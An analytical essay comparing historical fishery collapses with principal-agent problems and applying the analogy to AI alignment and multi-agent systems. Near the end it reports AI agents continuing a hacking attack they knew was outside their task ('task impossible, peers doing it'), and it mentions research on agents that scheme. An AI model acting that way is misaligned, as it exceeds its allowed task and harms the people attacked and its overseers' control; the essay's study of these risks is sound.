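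Soviet whalers were loyal to their ministry but broke the whaling treaty. There is much less evidence that crews cheated their own employers. The clearest example is the Japanese catcher crews who killed several whales and delivered only the largest, but that account is second-hand. So most agents were faithful to whoever paid them. More loyalty to the regulator would have saved many humpbacks, but it would have done much less for fin whales or northern cod, because the official limits for those species were too high.

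### What the principals stood to lose

Some principals could do well out of a collapse. By Clark's reasoning, an owner of slow-growing whales may earn more by killing them all and investing the money elsewhere. Tanners who ran out of bison hides could buy cattle hides. Columbus Delano, the American interior secretary, wanted the bison gone. The agents who served these principals had not failed them.

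Northern cod fits the argument better, since nearly everyone involved lost something. But Munro points out that a coastal state has to decide whether it is trying to maximise benefits for the whole nation, the fishing regions, the boats or the processing plants. If it doesn't, he warns, its policies towards foreign fleets are likely to be confused or even destructive. The same question applied to Canada's own fleet, and different groups answered it differently.

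The losses also came later than the gains. Suppose a minister allows boats to take 130,000 tonnes a year from the example stock, instead of the sustainable 100,000, and leaves office after four years. By then, fishing towns have had an extra 120,000 tonnes, and the stock has fallen from 500,000 tonnes to about 375,000. The next minister must cut the catch by 28 per cent just to stop the decline. The first minister gave voters in those towns what they wanted at each election, but those who stay now face smaller catches because of the extra fish taken earlier.

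### Rivalry between principals

Rivalry explains the whaling and mackerel disputes well. *Overcoming principal-agent problems to improve cooperative governance of internationally shared fisheries* calls non-cooperation the norm for shared stocks and describes the history of global fisheries as a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in which the two perfect skippers each earn their owner a payoff of 1.

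The collapse of northern cod is harder to blame on weak treaties. Canada controlled most of the stock from 1977, and in 1989 Munro wrote that foreign fishing in Canada's Atlantic waters had steadily declined and would probably approach zero. Most of the overfishing took place within quotas that scientists and ministers wrongly thought were safe, and a better treaty would not have corrected that mistake.

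Canada also had internal rivalries, between inshore fishers and trawler companies and between the federal and provincial governments, which help explain why the minister would not halve the quota for 1989. But the federal government had the legal power to set that quota, while no one had the legal power to set one for whales.

Beddington, Agnew and Clark, in *Current Problems in the Management of Marine Fisheries*, list the failure to enforce "unpalatable but necessary" cuts among the widely accepted causes of the crisis in fisheries. They argue that the tools for good management exist and have sometimes succeeded, but few governments use them. If so, rivalry between countries is only one of several reasons governments allow too much fishing.

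### Obedience and unwelcome advice

Whether more loyalty would have helped depends on what the agent is loyal to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A skipper who fills the hold as ordered is loyal to the owner's instructions. But if the owner will also want fish in ten years, the skipper may serve the owner's interests better by reporting that most of the catch is too young to have bred.

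More obedient agents would have prevented few of the collapses and would have sped some of them up. Soviet crews would have met more of their targets, and trawler skippers off Newfoundland were already loyal enough to call in other company ships when they found a big school of cod.

Giving more unwelcome advice might have helped, but the people who did give it had mixed results. The Soviet inspector who reported the killing of bowhead whales got it stopped, but Yuri Mikhalev's warning to the fisheries minister changed nothing. A decision about one small hunt was much easier to change than a target for the whole industry.

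The strongest case for franker advice is the cod assessment of 1986. Suppose the scientific committee had told the minister plainly that fishing was twice as intense as intended, and he had halved the catch in 1987 and 1988. At the average landings of those years, boats would have left about 240,000 tonnes in the sea, a large amount compared with the roughly 400,000 tonnes of mature cod alive in 1988. But the minister might have refused, as his government did in 1989. And if natural deaths rose as steeply in the early 1990s as they do in the fisheries department's model, most of the spared fish would have died before they could rebuild the stock.

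Großmann warns against treating every bad outcome as proof that an agent was misaligned, and compares this to hindsight in negligence law, where courts ask what a person could have known at the time. By that standard, the scientists who overestimated the cod stock in the early 1980s were mistaken rather than disloyal. The committee is harder to excuse for forecasting growth in November 1986, when it already knew of those errors.

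### Catching, knowing and bargaining

Agents who were better at catching fish would have hastened most of the collapses. Norwegian herring are the clearest example, because the power block and sonar let crews keep filling their nets as the stock disappeared. Where a regulator enforces a sound catch limit, as the halibut commission largely did off Alaska, better equipment mainly shortens the season.

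Better knowledge would have helped northern cod most, because until 1989 the people setting quotas believed those quotas were safe. It would have helped less after 1989, when ministers went against the scientific advice, or in the Soviet Union, where officials ignored accurate reports on the whales.

A regulator who knows more about the fleet does not always end up with more fish. Vestergaard describes a model in which a regulator pays boats to reveal whether their costs are high or low. These payments make the arrangement more expensive, and the stock settles higher than it would if the regulator already knew the costs.

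Bargaining offers the most hope where countries share a stock, but winning one country a larger share of the catch is a different skill from getting every country to take less. The Dutch whaling delegates were good at defending their own fleet, and better delegates with the same instructions might only have won the Netherlands more whales. The whaling nations needed a way to check each other's catches and punish cheating.

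In the game with two skippers, if fishing hard always brings a fine of 2, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other skipper does. Both skippers therefore hold back, so each owner earns 100 and neither pays the fine. For northern cod, the missing skill was persuading fishing towns to accept a smaller quota, perhaps by offering aid before the closure instead of after it.

### The argument about AI

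Kulveit and colleagues, who warn that people could gradually lose influence to AI, make a similar argument about loyal machines. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour. If AI replaced that labour, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Where markets already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems might also pursue those rewards more effectively.

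Newfoundland's experience partly supports this. The cod fishery depended on thousands of workers who could vote, and they received aid when it closed. But ministers had kept quotas high to protect those workers' jobs. Dependence on human labour can give a government reason to meet people's immediate needs, but not necessarily to protect the resources they will need later.

One of the paper's authors has written that even a fully loyal AI representative for every person might not solve collective problems in people's favour. The author is unsure, and thinks the answer depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, for instance, the diplomats might reach a settlement, or they might compete to make commitments they cannot take back. In fisheries, the effect has depended on what people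 got better at. Sonar made it easier to catch the last fish, and satellites have made it easier to see who breaks the rules.

Some critics reply that a properly obedient AI would be an extension of its user, more like an artificial limb than a separate agent. It would make people more capable and leave the decisions to them. This could close the gap between principal and agent, but users would still compete with each other. A man who fishes from his own boat has no agent to mistrust, and if he limits his catch, his neighbours can still take the fish he leaves.

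Others expect loyal AI advisers to warn people in time. Before adopting a new way of running a company or a government, people could ask their advisers whether it would leave them powerless, and choose something else if so. A critic who makes this argument concedes that problems requiring coordination might be different. Overfishing of a shared stock is such a problem. Whaling governments had scientific advice to cut their catches in the 1950s, but each could expect the others to kill the whales it spared. A warning is more useful to a principal who can act on it alone, as Canada could with most of its cod.

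The two sides also disagree about how much a competitor loses by showing restraint. Suppose two groups compete for power, and only one requires its AI to keep humans in charge. Defenders of the paper expect that group to lose. Critics reply that its AI could compete just as hard and still leave the final decisions to humans, giving up almost nothing. In the example fishery, a skipper who cut his fishing by a third lost a third of his catch. If a group loses much less than that by keeping humans in charge, overfishing is a poor basis for predicting what will happen.

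*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solved technical alignment. But it guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

### Newer replies from 2026

Großmann agrees with Kulveit and colleagues on the main point and argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems can still form a harmful group. The evidence for this is incomplete because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of the experiments cited established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, AI agents drained a shared energy reserve through the combined effect of many small decisions, so a test of any single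 decision could miss the harm.

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers gave software tasks to teams of AI agents and to single agents. The teams divided the work into parts, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole task. A single agent was more likely to consider the whole problem. Canada set its 1991 cod quota in a similar way. Two committees and the minister each handled one step, and by the end the government's own target was no longer part of the decision.

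*Institutional AI* (2026) argues for institutions that change what each agent gains from its choices, as the fine does in the game with two skippers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) emphasizes loyalty instead. It attributes coordination problems among AI agents to hidden information and conflicting goals, and uses the same framework to explain why some agents scheme. If scheming is common, AI agents are not faithful, and an argument that assumes they are will miss much of the danger.

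*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, sorts AI systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may share a set of rules, or there may be no central authority. Reid and colleagues argue that as control becomes more divided, any single organisation can carry out fewer of the remedies. The rough counterparts in fisheries are, in that order, northern cod after 1977, Antarctic whaling under the International Whaling Commission, and the Grand Banks in the 1960s. The cod collapsed even though one government controlled most of the stock, so unified control was not enough.

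Most of the AI arguments draw their examples from outside fisheries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the economy, culture and states, while Großmann's examples include policing and computer security. The AI agents in GovSim fish an imaginary lake, and the resource in *Draining the Energy Commons* is an energy reserve that grows like a fish stock. Clarke, Munro, Vestergaard, and Beddington's team write about real fisheries but not about AI. The link between the historical collapses and AI is therefore an analogy, and it is weaker wherever AI agents differ from human ones.

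### How AI agents differ from crews and officials

AI agents can conduct thousands of negotiations at once without getting tired, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out. This might make it practical for hundreds of boat owners to agree on a catch limit. But agents that follow fixed rules exactly can miss an easy deal. If one offers a discount only after three refusals and the other walks away after two, they will never agree.

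A company can also run many copies of one model, and copies tend to make similar choices. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why this can overload a shared resource. Suppose N boats each choose a fishing ground with probability p, and the correlation between any two boats' choices is c. The variance of the number that choose it is:

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)c)

Suppose 200 boats each choose between two fishing grounds with even odds, so that on average 100 go to each. If they choose independently, the standard deviation of the number at each ground is about 7 boats. If the correlation c between any two boats' choices is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32, so one ground will often be badly overcrowded.

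Copies can also repeat one another's errors. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted global outcomes. If every regulator used the same model to assess its fish stocks, and the model slightly overestimated them, a second opinion from another copy would probably not reveal the error. In 1986, Newfoundland's inshore fishers could at least seek an independent opinion by hiring outside biologists.

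Newfoundland's inshore fishers complained early partly because they needed cod to reach the coast. An AI agent has no livelihood that depends on the stock, so it would lack that reason to speak up. It would also lack some reasons to stay silent, such as the bonus that Soviet inspectors lost if they stopped an illegal hunt.

People also disobey quietly. Dmitry Tormosov saved the whale records that his institute was supposed to burn. An AI system that reliably followed instructions would have destroyed them. Current AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, but this can make matters worse. Großmann describes a hacking incident in which agents recognised that an attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." A skipper reasons in much the same way when he expects other boats to take whatever he leaves.
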